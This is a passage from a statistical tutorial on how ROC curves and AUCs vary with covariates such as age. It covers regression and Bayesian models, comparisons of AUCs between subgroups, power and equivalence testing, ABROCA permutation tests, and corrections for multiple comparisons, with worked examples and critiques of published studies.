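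4. For each case and each chosen rate p, record 1 if the placement value is above 1 − p and 0 otherwise.
5. Regress these zeros and ones on Φ⁻¹(p), age and, if wanted, their product, using a probit model, which is the regression that has Φ in its formula.

Each case appears in the regression several times, so its records are not independent and the usual standard errors do not apply. Janes and colleagues use the bootstrap instead.

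The paper applies the method to one of the newborn hearing tests, with 5,056 ears, of which 149 were cases. The estimates are α₀ = −1.273, α₁ = 0.937 and α₂ = 0.0448 per month of age, with no α₃ term. With these estimates, the binormal formula gives an AUC of 0.52 at what the paper lists as 30 months and 0.76 at 50 months, a change from near-guessing to useful discrimination. However, the 95% interval for the age coefficient runs from −0.010 to 0.100, so the data are also compatible with no effect of age.

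The ROC-GLM can include covariates that exist only for cases, such as disease stage, and its extension, the ROC-GAM, replaces the straight-line effects with smooth curves. Both depend on the model for controls, because an error in that model changes every placement value. The formula can also give an invalid curve at extreme ages. A valid ROC curve never falls as p increases, so α₁ + α₃x must not be negative, but ordinary regression does not guarantee this at ages with few people.

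### Bayesian nonparametric models

The methods so far restrict how the shape of the score distribution may vary with age. A Bayesian nonparametric model loosens this by building each distribution out of several normal ones:

F₁(y | x) = Σ ωₗ Φ((y − μₗ(x))/σₗ)

Each component l has a weight ωₗ, a standard deviation σₗ and a mean μₗ(x) that changes with age. A separate model of the same kind describes the controls. As the means move apart or together, the distribution can become wider, more skewed or two-peaked. The data determine how many components matter, up to a limit that is ten by default in the ROCnReg package. The means usually follow splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots.

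The computer then draws thousands of sets of parameters that are plausible given the data and the prior assumptions. Each set produces an ROC curve for every age. At each age, the average of these curves is the estimate, and their percentiles give a 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.

For the synthetic body-mass data, *ROCnReg* compares a straight-line model with normal errors against a flexible model with up to ten components and splines. The flexible model has better predictive fit, with a lower WAIC for both controls (11,833 versus 12,175) and cases (3,910 versus 4,008). Data simulated from the straight-line model also fail to reproduce the skewness of the observed scores. Under the flexible model, age has a clearly non-linear effect on discrimination in women.

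Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez tested the same approach for the covariate-adjusted curve in six simulated scenarios, with 50 to 300 controls and 50 to 200 cases. When the effect of age on controls was linear, the flexible model did about as well as the linear one. When the effect was curved, the linear model failed and did not improve with larger samples. The flexible model's 95% intervals contained the true value 92% to 99% of the time.

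These models still assume that the weights ωₗ do not change with age, so the splines have to account for any change in the shape of the distribution. The analyst also has to choose the number of knots and the priors, and check that the sampler has converged. The computation can be slow on large datasets.

### The adjusted curve from placement values

The AROC needs much less modelling than the conditional curves because only the controls' scores require a model. The analyst estimates how controls' scores depend on age, uses this to calculate each case's placement value, and then works directly with those values. With a location-scale model for controls, the placement value of a case aged x with score y is

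PV = G₀((y − μ₀(x))/σ₀(x)).

The estimated AROC at false positive rate p is the share of cases whose placement value is above 1 − p. For example, if four cases have placement values of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45, only the first is above 0.90, so the true positive rate is 25% at a false positive rate of 10%. At a false positive rate of 30%, the first two are above the cutoff of 0.70, so the true positive rate is 50%.

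The area under this curve is the mean placement value, here 0.70. A case with placement value u counts as positive at every false positive rate above 1 − u, so its own curve is 0 up to 1 − u and 1 after that, with area u. The AROC is the average of the cases' individual curves, so its area is the average of their placement values.

Ties count as half, as in the ordinary AUC. The mean placement value among cases of one age is the conditional AUC at that age, so plotting placement values against age is a quick first check of whether discrimination varies. Some papers, including that of Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez, instead define the placement value as the share of controls who score above the case, which makes the conditional AUC one minus the mean.

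A wrong model for controls can distort individual thresholds more than the AROC. When Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez analysed the body-mass data for men and women together, the linear and flexible models gave fairly similar AROCs, but the thresholds needed for a false positive rate of 30% at each age differed substantially. A hospital that set its thresholds with the linear model could therefore miss its intended false positive rate at some ages, despite the similar AROCs.

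### Thin data, gaps and bandwidths

Estimates are most likely to be unreliable at the ends of the age range. In the simulations of Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez, the estimated thresholds varied most there. Splines without interior knots made the estimates less variable when the true effect was simple, but in one scenario with a curved effect they produced a large bias at the ends. An upturn or downturn in the last few years of a plotted AUC curve may therefore be an artifact, especially if it moves when the analyst changes the knots or leaves out a few people.

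A worse problem arises when the ages of cases and controls do not fully overlap. If the youngest case is 50, the data contain no information about how well the score separates cases from controls at 30. Stratification makes this obvious, because an age band without cases has no ROC curve. A regression model still produces a smooth curve for age 30 by extending its fitted lines. The interval around that curve may be fairly narrow too, because the calculation assumes the lines have the right shape. Plotting the ages of cases and controls side by side shows which ages have data on both, and the analyst can limit the estimates to those ages.

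Kernel methods also depend heavily on the bandwidth. If it is too small, the AUC curve wiggles because each estimate uses data from only a few people. If it is too large, a real decline at old ages gets averaged away. The usual automatic method, cross-validation, picks the bandwidth that best predicts the scores of people left out of the fit, which may not be a good bandwidth for the ROC curve. Inácio and colleagues describe a similar mismatch for ordinary ROC curves, where the best bandwidth for estimating a density is not the best for estimating the distribution functions that the curve uses. An easy check is to redraw the AUC curve with half and double the chosen bandwidth, since a trend that vanishes in either plot is weak evidence that discrimination varies.

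### Software

Several R packages implement these methods. ROCnReg covers the pooled, conditional and adjusted curves. npROCRegression, whose manual is Rodriguez-Alvarez and Roca-Pardinas (2023), *Kernel-Based Nonparametric ROC Regression Modelling*, focuses on kernel methods. The package tram implements Sewak and Hothorn's approach.

| Package and function | Method | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
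| ROCnReg, cROC.sp | Induced regression with straight-line means | Conditional curves and AUCs |
| ROCnReg, cROC.kernel | Induced regression with kernel smoothing | Conditional curves and AUCs for one continuous covariate |
| ROCnReg, cROC.bnp | Bayesian mixture of normals | Conditional curves, AUCs and thresholds for several covariates |
| ROCnReg, AROC.bnp | Bayesian model for controls, then placement values | The covariate-adjusted curve and its area |
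| npROCRegression, INPROCreg | Induced regression with kernel smoothing | Conditional and adjusted curves for one continuous covariate, with an optional test for a covariate effect |
| npROCRegression, DNPROCreg | Direct regression with smooth effects (ROC-GAM) | Conditional curves and AUCs for several covariates |
| tram | Transformation models | Conditional curves and AUCs, with the transformation estimated from the data |

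INPROCreg uses cross-validation to choose four bandwidths, one for the mean and one for the variance in each class. Setting a bandwidth to zero gives a straight-line fit, so it is easy to check how much a result depends on the smoothing. The popular packages pROC and nsROC did not handle covariates explicitly when *ROCnReg* reviewed them in 2021, so their users had to stratify by hand.

### Physical activity and mortality

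The conclusion can depend on the choice of model. In *ROC Analysis with Covariate Adjustment Using Neural Network Models*, Hammouri, Zou and colleagues (2025) asked how well physical activity predicts death and whether this depends on age. They used an American health survey in which 5,006 adults aged 20 to 80 wore activity monitors for seven days. Of these, 403 died (166 women and 237 men). People who died had been less active on average, so a high score means low activity.

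The researchers used induced regression with neural networks in place of lines or splines. In each class, one network predicts the mean activity from age and body mass index, and another, trained on the squared residuals, predicts the variance. The errors are normal, so the binormal formula gives the AUC. For comparison, the researchers replaced the networks with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and also fitted a conventional semiparametric model.

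The three methods disagreed on how the AUC for deaths within three years changed with age. The network's AUC rose steadily with age in both sexes. The random forest's fluctuated with no clear trend, while the semiparametric model's fell with age in women and stayed flat in men. Across both sexes and follow-up periods of three, five and eight years, the network's AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.72 at age 20 and from 0.62 to 0.79 at age 60.

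Hammouri and colleagues conclude that activity is a better predictor in older people, and that the other methods missed this or gave inconsistent patterns because they weren't flexible enough. They advise caution where deaths were few, particularly among the young. The small number of deaths among the young weakens the main conclusion more than they allow, because showing that the AUC rises from age 20 to age 60 requires knowing the AUC at 20.

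The 403 people who died had a mean age of 67, with a standard deviation of about 14. If their ages were normally distributed, only about 2 would have been under 30 and about 10 under 40. The real numbers may be somewhat higher, since the age limit of 80 probably leaves a longer tail on the young side, but not all of these deaths occurred within three years. With ten deaths and many survivors, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.60 would extend about 0.19 in each direction, enough to cover nearly the whole range of AUCs in the study. The network can narrow this uncertainty by using data from older people, but only if the pattern it learned from them also holds for the young.

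The paper gives no confidence intervals for the AUC curves, so readers cannot tell whether the network's trend is larger than its sampling error, or whether the three methods differ by more than chance. The researchers could have estimated these intervals by refitting each model in bootstrap samples.

The appeal to flexibility is also doubtful, because even straight-line means can produce a steady rise with age. A simpler model could miss the rise if it came from changes in the spread of activity and the model held that spread constant. The paper does not report the fitted means and spreads, which would show whether this happened.

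The simulations do not settle the matter either, since they compare the network with the random forest but include no results for the semiparametric model. Each simulated dataset has at least 5,000 people, half of them cases, so it has far more cases than the survey had deaths. The network usually estimated mean scores with less error than the forest, but in a scenario with a strongly curved effect and 20,000 people, its mean squared error for controls was 0.051, against 0.018 for the forest.

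An outlier may also have distorted the results for men. Male survivors had a mean activity count of 747 with a standard deviation of 961, while the standard deviation was about 250 in women and in the men who died. A single count of about 46,000 among the 2,384 male survivors would be enough to explain the difference. Because the network minimises squared errors, such a value could inflate the estimated spread at nearby ages and push the AUC there towards 0.5. If it belonged to a young man, it could help create a rising trend in AUC with age.

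The data are thinnest at the ages where the network's trend begins, and the three models' estimates differ even in the direction of the trend. Activity may still predict death better at older ages, as the network's curve suggests, but a more convincing analysis would check the extreme activity counts, restrict the curve to ages with a reasonable number of deaths, and show bootstrap intervals for all three models.

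## Comparing a few groups fixed in advance

When a covariate defines a few large groups, such as women and men, an analyst can estimate the AUC in each group and check whether the difference is larger than sampling error would explain. To use this approach with age, the analyst has to divide it into bands, so the result depends on the cut points.

### The test for separate groups

The test divides the gap between the two AUCs by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample:

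z = (AUC₁ − AUC₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two AUCs. If the true AUCs are equal and the groups are reasonably large, z is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond 1.96 in either direction gives p < 0.05.

The squared standard errors add because the groups contain different people, which makes the sampling errors in their AUCs independent. When an analyst compares two models on the same people, these errors are correlated, because a patient who is hard to classify tends to lower both AUCs. As Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025) explain in *powerROC*, the formula then needs another term under the square root, −2 times the covariance of the two AUCs.

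Software labels the two versions unpaired and paired, or uncorrelated and correlated, which are easy to confuse. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin-cancer detection models, describes using the correlated version to compare subgroups and the uncorrelated version to compare models on the same subgroup, but these should be swapped. Treating two models' results on the same patients as independent usually makes the standard error too large and hides real differences.

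The test also treats the trained model as fixed. Its standard errors account for sampling variation in the test set, but not for variation from retraining the model. The test set should not include anyone from the training data.

### Estimating the standard errors

The usual method comes from *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988). It uses the cases' placement values, calculated among the group's own controls, and a corresponding value for each control: the share of the group's cases who score above that control, with ties counted as half. The squared standard error is

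SE² = (variance of the cases' values)/n₁ + (variance of the controls' values)/n₀

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of cases and controls.

In the six-person example from the first section, where the AUC was 0.72, the cases' values are 1, 0.67 and 0.5, with variance 0.065. The controls' values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1, with variance 0.120. The squared standard error is 0.065/3 + 0.120/3 = 0.062, so the standard error is 0.25. The 95% interval would run from 0.24 to 1.21, which includes impossible values above 1 and is very wide because there are only six people.

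*An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (2024) shows that DeLong's variance estimate can be biased in small samples. Its formula implies that the bias is negligible for most subgroup comparisons. With 50 cases, 450 controls and an AUC of 0.80, the bias is less than 1% of the variance. DeLong's method fails more seriously when every case in a small subgroup happens to outscore every control. All the placement values are then 1, so the method returns a standard error of zero, however few people the subgroup contains.

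An older formula needs only the AUC and the numbers of cases and controls, so it is useful for planning a study or checking a published result. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, write A for the AUC and use

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random cases both outscore one random control, and Q₂ is the chance that one random case outscores two random controls. If scores follow exponential distributions, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions gave similar standard errors when cases and controls were equally numerous.

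The bootstrap is a third option. The R package pROC (manual page *Compare two ROC curves*) draws 2,000 bootstrap samples by default and divides the observed AUC gap by the standard deviation of the gaps in those samples. It keeps the numbers of cases and controls fixed in each sample, because a resample of a small group might otherwise contain no cases.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.85 in group A, with 200 cases and 800 controls, and 0.80 in group B, with 50 cases and 450 controls. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives:

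| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Cases, controls | 200, 800 | 50, 450 |
| Q₁ | 0.739 | 0.667 |
| Q₂ | 0.781 | 0.711 |
| Standard error | 0.018 | 0.039 |

The standard error of the gap is √(0.018² + 0.039²), or about 0.042. Dividing the gap of 0.05 by this gives z = 1.18 and p = 0.24. The 95% interval is 0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.042, or about −0.03 to 0.13. The data are therefore compatible with discrimination in group B being anywhere from slightly better to much worse.

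The exponential assumption affects the result somewhat, because it makes cases' scores more spread out than controls' scores, and cases are scarce. Grolleau and colleagues use a variant by Newcombe that treats the two classes symmetrically. It gives standard errors of 0.015 and 0.033, so z rises to 1.37 and p falls to 0.17. An analyst who had the individual scores would use DeLong's method and not have to choose between the exponential assumption and Newcombe's variant.

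### How much data the test needs

Power is the chance that a test gives a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. If the true AUCs are 0.85 and 0.80, the study above has 22% power, so it would miss the difference almost four times out of five.

Researchers often aim for 80% power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, this requires the true gap to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The gap is currently 1.18 standard errors, and standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the study needs (2.80/1.18)² = 5.6 times as many people, or about 8,500 instead of 1,500, including about 280 cases in group B. With Newcombe's variant, the multiple would be 4.2.

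It matters a great deal who the extra people are:

| Change to the study | Standard error of the gap | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.042 | 22% |
| 450 more controls in group B | 0.042 | 22% |
| Twice as many people in group A (1,000 more) | 0.041 | 23% |
| 50 more cases in group B | 0.033 | 33% |
| 5.6 times as many people of every kind (about 7,000 more) | 0.018 | 80% |

Fifty extra cases in group B reduce the variance of the gap far more than a thousand extra people in group A, because variation among group B's cases accounts for almost four fifths of that variance. But as group B grows, group A increasingly limits the precision of the estimated gap. Group A's standard error alone is 0.0177, and 80% power requires the gap's standard error to be at most 0.0178.

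A study with a larger share of cases can be much smaller overall. In Hanley and McNeil's table of sample sizes, detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85 with 80% power requires 463 cases and 463 controls in each group. The table assumes a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. By the same formula, a two-sided test needs about 590 cases and 590 controls in each group, or roughly 2,400 people across both groups.

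### Showing that two groups are similar

A p-value of 0.24 does not show that the model works equally well in both groups. The interval from −0.03 to 0.13 includes zero, but it also includes a gap of 0.12, which could matter a great deal to group B. Hanley and McNeil warned that when a small study finds no significant difference, it may well have missed a real one. Borchers (2025) gives the same warning about algorithmic bias in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, writing that without enough power "the absence of evidence for bias is not necessarily evidence of fairness".

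Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that the groups are similar. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, in either direction. The analyst runs two one-sided tests, one against a gap of plus the margin and one against minus the margin, and concludes equivalence only if both are significant. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

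In the example, the 90% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.12. With a margin of 0.05, the study establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. The margin has to be chosen before the analyst sees the interval, because otherwise the analyst could pick a margin of 0.13 and conclude equivalence.

A reasonable margin depends on how the classifier will be used. Borchers declines to propose a general one and suggests researchers consider the stakes of the decision and the consequences of errors. Translating AUC gaps into missed cases can help with the choice. In a binormal model with equal spreads and a false positive rate of 10%, the true positive rate is 57% for a group with an AUC of 0.85, 53% at 0.83, and 46% at 0.80. Relative to the group at 0.85, a margin of 0.05 would therefore allow about 11 extra missed cases per hundred, and a margin of 0.02 about 5.

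Narrower margins require much larger samples. If both groups have a true AUC of 0.85 and the same mix of cases and controls as in the example, establishing equivalence within 0.05 with 80% power would take about 7,800 people, and a margin of 0.02 would take about 49,000. If the only concern is that the model works worse in group B, one of the two tests is enough, and the study can be somewhat smaller.

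A gap can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. For example, an interval from 0.003 to 0.012 excludes zero but shows equivalence within 0.02.

### Curves that cross

Two groups can have equal AUCs but different ROC curves, like the two binormal curves in the first section, which both had an AUC of 0.76. At a false positive rate of 5%, the curve with unequal spreads was far higher. The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 35%, and at 60% the true positive rate is 90% with equal spreads and 80% with unequal ones. The AUC test can't detect this difference at any sample size, because the AUCs are equal.

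If the model will operate at a known false positive rate, the most direct solution is to compare the groups' true positive rates at that rate. pROC does this with the bootstrap. Otherwise, an analyst can compare the whole curves. Hanley and McNeil point to a test for binormal curves that compares both parameters at once, the distance between the classes and the ratio of their spreads. It can detect a difference between curves that cross, but it assumes the curves are binormal.

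A permutation test avoids that assumption. The analyst measures the distance between the two curves, then repeatedly reassigns people to the two groups at random and recalculates the distance each time. If the observed distance is larger than almost all of the random ones, chance is a poor explanation for it. pROC includes such a test, by Venkatraman, which permutes ranks instead of raw scores. A significant result means the curves differ somewhere, but the analyst still has to plot them to see where and by how much.

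### ABROCA and its inflation by chance

Audits of educational software often measure the distance between curves with ABROCA, the absolute area between two ROC curves:

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC_A(p) − ROC_B(p)| dp

Gardner, Brooks and Baker proposed ABROCA in 2019 for models that predict how students will do. It uses the absolute difference between the curves, so regions where group A's curve is higher don't cancel regions where group B's is higher. The crossing curves above have an AUC gap of zero but an ABROCA of about 0.10. When the curves do not cross, ABROCA equals the size of the AUC gap.

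The absolute value also biases ABROCA upward. Even if two populations have identical ROC curves, the curves from two samples will differ a little by chance, and every difference adds to the area. The AUC gap averages out near zero over repeated samples because it can be positive or negative.

Borchers and Baker (2024) measured this effect in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*. They simulated two equally large groups in which a model had the same true curve, with an AUC of 0.8, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 people in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 people, the range covering 95% of the values had a lower limit of 0.03, so even an unusually low result would look like a small bias. The inflation was worse when one group or one class made up 90% of the data, and when the true AUCs were close together,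 which is where ABROCA is supposed to be more informative than the AUC gap.

Treating any ABROCA above a fixed cut-off, such as 0.05, as bias would therefore flag many fair models in small samples. Borchers tested whether a standard distribution could describe ABROCA under the null hypothesis and found that none fitted well. The paper instead proposes a permutation test that uses ABROCA as the distance between the curves. The p-value is the share of random shuffles of the group labels that give a larger ABROCA than the real groups.

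The shuffled values are inflated by chance too, so the comparison accounts for the inflation. A bootstrap interval doesn't account for it, because every resampled ABROCA is positive and the interval can never include zero. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* by Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audits models that predict whether students will answer the next question correctly. For students from one set of neighbourhoods, one model's ABROCA was 0.004, with a bootstrap interval from 0.005 to 0.016. The interval lies above both zero and the estimate, yet the permutation p-value was 0.87.

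The permutation test corrects for chance but still needs a large test set to detect small gaps. In Borchers's simulations with balanced groups, a test set of 1,000 people gave 80% power only for AUC gaps of 0.1 or more, and a gap of 0.05 often needed well over 2,000. Much of this sample size requirement is due to the size of the gap rather than to ABROCA. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, a simple test comparing AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75 would also need about 2,700 people in a balanced design.

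Shuffling labels has a weakness that these simulations do not address. It simulates groups that are alike in every respect, including how common cases are and how high scores run, while the null hypothesis is only that their ROC curves are equal. In the worked example, group B has 50 cases among 500 people, but a shuffled group of 500 would have about 83. The shuffled curves would therefore vary too little, and the test would find differences too easily. Shuffling separately among cases and among controls preserves each group's number of cases and controls. If one group's scores also run higher, the analyst can first replace each score with its percentile among the controls of the same group, which aligns the groups' scores without changing either group's ROC curve.

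ABROCA is most useful when ROC curves cross, but often they barely do. In the main comparisons of Dang and colleagues, ABROCA was between 0.015 and 0.023, and the absolute AUC gap was within 0.001 of it. The AUC gap is simpler and would have led to the same conclusions, and its sign also shows which group has the lower AUC.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the groups do not differ. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. An analyst who compares several groups, models and outcomes therefore has to correct for the number of tests.

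With three or more groups, an analyst can first test whether all the AUCs are equal. The analyst averages the AUCs, weighting each by 1/SE², then sums the squared differences from this average using the same weights. If the true AUCs are equal, the sum approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups. For example, with AUCs of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.78 and standard errors of 0.018, 0.039 and 0.030, comparing only the first and last gives p = 0.045, which looks significant, but the joint test gives p = 0.10.

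The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The three-group example has three possible pairs, so a p-value of 0.045 becomes 0.14. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used this correction in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, a study of a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They compared each subgroup with all the remaining X-rays. Comparing it with the full dataset would have included the subgroup on both sides, which would have made the gap look smaller and the two AUCs correlated.

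Readers can sometimes check such results from the published intervals. The X-ray model had an AUC of 0.88 in patients up to 60 and 0.83 in older ones, both with intervals of ±0.01. Dividing 0.01 by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 0.005 for each AUC, which implies about 0.007 for their difference. The difference of 0.05 is therefore about seven times its standard error, and it would remain significant after correction for hundreds of tests, even allowing for rounding. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that only one AUC difference was significant, in a group that an algorithm had found.

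The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, instead of the chance of having any. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its rank)/m, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. Dang and colleagues applied this to 44 tests. One model's difference between male and female students had p = 0.025, which would have been significant only if at least 22 of the 44 p-values had been that small. That difference was not significant after the correction, and neither were several differences by age with p-values up to 0.035.

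The number of permutations also limits what a corrected test can detect. Dang and colleagues used 200, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. A Bonferroni correction for 44 tests would have required a p-value of about 0.0011 or less, so no difference, however large, could have been significant. Reaching that threshold would have required at least 879 permutations.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power, so it is better to choose a few important comparisons in advance than to test everything and correct afterwards. Anyone who tests ten groupings and reports the three most interesting still has to correct for ten.

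### Several records from one person

The formulas above assume that every record comes from a different person. Many datasets contain several scans, visits or answers per person, and records from the same person tend to be similar. Fifty scans from ten patients carry less information than fifty scans from fifty patients, so treating repeated records as independent makes standard errors too small and p-values too low.

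The effect can be large even when the resemblance is weak. For a simple average, having m records per person with a correlation of r multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. In one of the datasets that Dang and colleagues used, students contributed about 130 predictions each. With a correlation of 0.02, the variance would be 3.6 times as large and the standard error almost twice as large. The formula is only a rough guide for an AUC, where the effect also depends on whether a person's records include both classes.

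The solution is to resample people. In each bootstrap sample, the analyst draws people at random and keeps all the records of each person drawn. In a permutation test, the analyst shuffles group labels between people, so all of a person's records get the same label. Dang and colleagues did both in their main analysis. For their analysis of 195 mathematics skills, however, they shuffled individual answers. After correction, 39 skills showed a significant difference between poorer students and others. They describe this count as an upper bound, because shuffling single answers understates chance variation.

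Sometimes one person contributes to both groups, as when a study compares frontal and lateral X-rays and some patients have both. The two AUCs are then correlated, so the simple z-test no longer applies. Resampling whole patients and recalculating the gap each time also accounts for this correlation. Surveys that sample by household or district, or give people unequal weights, need standard errors that account for the sampling design. For these surveys, *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) keeps the same z-statistic for independent samples but estimates the variances with the bootstrap or with versions of the jackknife, which recalculate the AUC with parts of the sample left out.

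## Testing for change along a continuous covariate such as age

Splitting age at 60 groups a 59-year-old with a 41-year-old rather than with a 61-year-old. This keeps the comparison simple but discards information about where discrimination changes with age, and sometimes about whether it changes.

Suppose a model's AUC rises from 0.70 at age 40 to 0.85 at 60, then falls back to 0.70 at 80. If ages are spread evenly, the age-adjusted AUC is the same below and above 60, so comparing those two age groups would miss the pattern at any sample size.

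Splitting participants by age also reduces power when discrimination changes steadily with age. If the trend is a straight line, comparing people above and below the median age loses about as much information as discarding 25% of the participants when ages are spread evenly, or 36% when they are normally distributed. Using more age bands would recover some of that information but leave fewer cases in each band.

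### The test of constant discrimination

Rodríguez-Álvarez, Roca-Pardiñas and Cadarso-Suárez (2011), in *ROC curve and covariates*, proposed a test that keeps age continuous. The null hypothesis is

H₀: ROCₓ(p) = AROC(p) for every false positive rate p and every age x.

This is another way of writing that the conditional curve is the same at every age.

The 2011 test estimates the conditional ROC curves by induced regression with kernel smoothers. The estimates differ a little between ages even if the true curves are the same, so a test needs a measure of how far they depart from a common curve and a way to estimate how large that measure gets by chance.

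Rodríguez-Álvarez, Roca-Pardiñas and colleagues (2016), in *Bootstrap-based procedures for inference in nonparametric ROC regression analysis*, give both for a related test based on the ROC-GAM, the additive model that describes the ROC curve directly. With age as the only covariate and the usual probit form, the model is

ROCₓ(p) = Φ(β₀ + f(x) + h₀(p)).

The function h₀ sets the shape of the curve, and the smooth function f raises or lowers the curve with age. Because f averages zero by construction, the null hypothesis is that f(x) = 0 at every age. Everyone then has the same curve, Φ(β₀ + h₀(p)). The paper offers two statistics, both summed over the ages xⱼ of the cases:

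T₁ = Σ |f̂(xⱼ)| and T₂ = Σ f̂(xⱼ)²

Here f̂ is the estimate of f. Both statistics are above zero even when the null hypothesis is true, because an estimated function is never perfectly flat. T₂ gives more weight to large departures at a few ages.

### Simulating data with constant discrimination

To find out how large T₁ or T₂ gets by chance, the analyst generates data that resemble the real data except that discrimination does not change with age. Shuffling ages among people would not achieve this, because it would also remove any tendency for scores to rise with age, which the null hypothesis allows. Rodríguez-Álvarez and colleagues use these steps instead:

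1. Estimate how the mean and spread of the controls' scores depend on age, and calculate the standardised residuals.
2. Fit the model without f, which gives a single curve R(p) for all ages.
3. Give each control a new score, equal to the estimated mean at their age plus the estimated spread times a randomly drawn residual.
4. Give each case a new score. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1, find the false positive rate p* at which R(p*) = u, and use the score that a share p* of controls of that age exceed.
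5. Fit the full model to the new data and calculate the statistic.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several hundred times. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics that are larger than the real one.

Step 4 gives the new cases the required curve. A new case reaches the threshold for false positive rate p if p* is no larger than p, which happens when u is no larger than R(p). Since u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this has probability R(p) at every age.

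For example, suppose R(0.1) = 0.5 and the random draw is u = 0.5. Then p* is 0.1, and the case gets the score that 10% of controls of the same age exceed. If the controls' scores are normal with standard deviation 1 and mean 2.0 at age 45 and 3.2 at age 75, the new score is 3.28 for a 45-year-old and 4.48 for a 75-year-old. Scores still rise with age, but they separate cases from controls equally well at both ages.

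The simulation keeps each person's real age. If the real data contain few cases over 80, the simulated data do too, and the test accounts for the extra noise at those ages.

The method assumes that scores are continuous and that controls' scores follow a location-scale model, in which age changes only their mean and spread. A classifier that outputs rounded probabilities, with many people tied at 0.00, violates the continuity assumption.

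### Body mass index in men and women

In the R package npROCRegression, INPROCreg runs the 2011 test and DNPROCreg runs the additive test. The package's example data contain 2,840 simulated people, modelled on the Spanish study of body mass index and cardiovascular risk. A case is someone with at least two risk factors (Rodriguez-Alvarez and Roca-Pardinas).

For the 1,317 men, the 2011 test gives p = 0.095. For the 1,523 women, the software prints a p-value of 0 because no bootstrap sample produced a statistic as large as the observed one. With 500 bootstrap samples, p < 0.002 would be more accurate.

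Pardo-Fernández and colleagues applied the same test to part of the original data and also found an effect of age in women but not in men. There were more cases among men (209) than among women (136), so a shortage of cases does not explain the result in men.

These results do not establish that men and women differ. Two groups with similar age effects can easily fall on opposite sides of the 5% line. A direct comparison needs a model in which each sex has its own age curve:

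ROC(p) = Φ(β₀ + β_sex + f(age) + f_sex(age) + h₀(p))

Here f is the age effect that men and women share, and f_sex is each sex's departure from it. The null hypothesis is that f_sex is zero for both sexes. In the example data, DNPROCreg prints a p-value of 0 with both statistics, which is strong evidence that age affects discrimination differently in men and women.

### How much change the test can detect

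Rodríguez-Álvarez and colleagues measured the power of the additive test in simulations, using 1,000 datasets per setting with equal numbers of cases and controls. In the one-covariate setting, the mean and spread of the scores changed with the covariate even when discrimination was constant, so the simulations also show whether such shifts cause the test to give wrong results.

The table gives the share of datasets in which T₂ was significant at the 5% level. The AUCs follow from the binormal formula.

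| True AUC at the lowest, middle and highest covariate value | 50 cases, 50 controls | 200 cases, 200 controls | 1,000 cases, 1,000 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76, 0.76, 0.76 (no change) | 7.7% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.70, 0.76, 0.79 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 21.0% |
| 0.64, 0.76, 0.81 | 9.2% | 17.5% | 67.3% |
| 0.51, 0.76, 0.85 | 16.1% | 55.7% | 99.9% |

The first row shows that shifts in the scores rarely cause false alarms, although there are somewhat too many with 50 people in each class. The last row is more worrying because, with 200 cases and 200 controls, the test missed a fall in discrimination to near chance in 44% of datasets. This is partly because the change is concentrated at the ends of the covariate's range. Over the middle half, the AUC only goes from 0.74 to 0.78. A failure confined to the very old would be hard to detect for the same reason.

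The test detects an effect much more often when the effect is larger and affects more people. In another setting, the AUC rises from 0.50 in the middle of the covariate's range to 0.92 at both ends, with a second covariate held at its middle value. T₂ detected this change in 98% of datasets with 200 people per class, but in only 29% of those with 50.

At the 1% level, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.8% to 2.4% across settings and sample sizes, so a p-value just below 0.01 can be weaker evidence than it appears.

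### Testing a single coefficient

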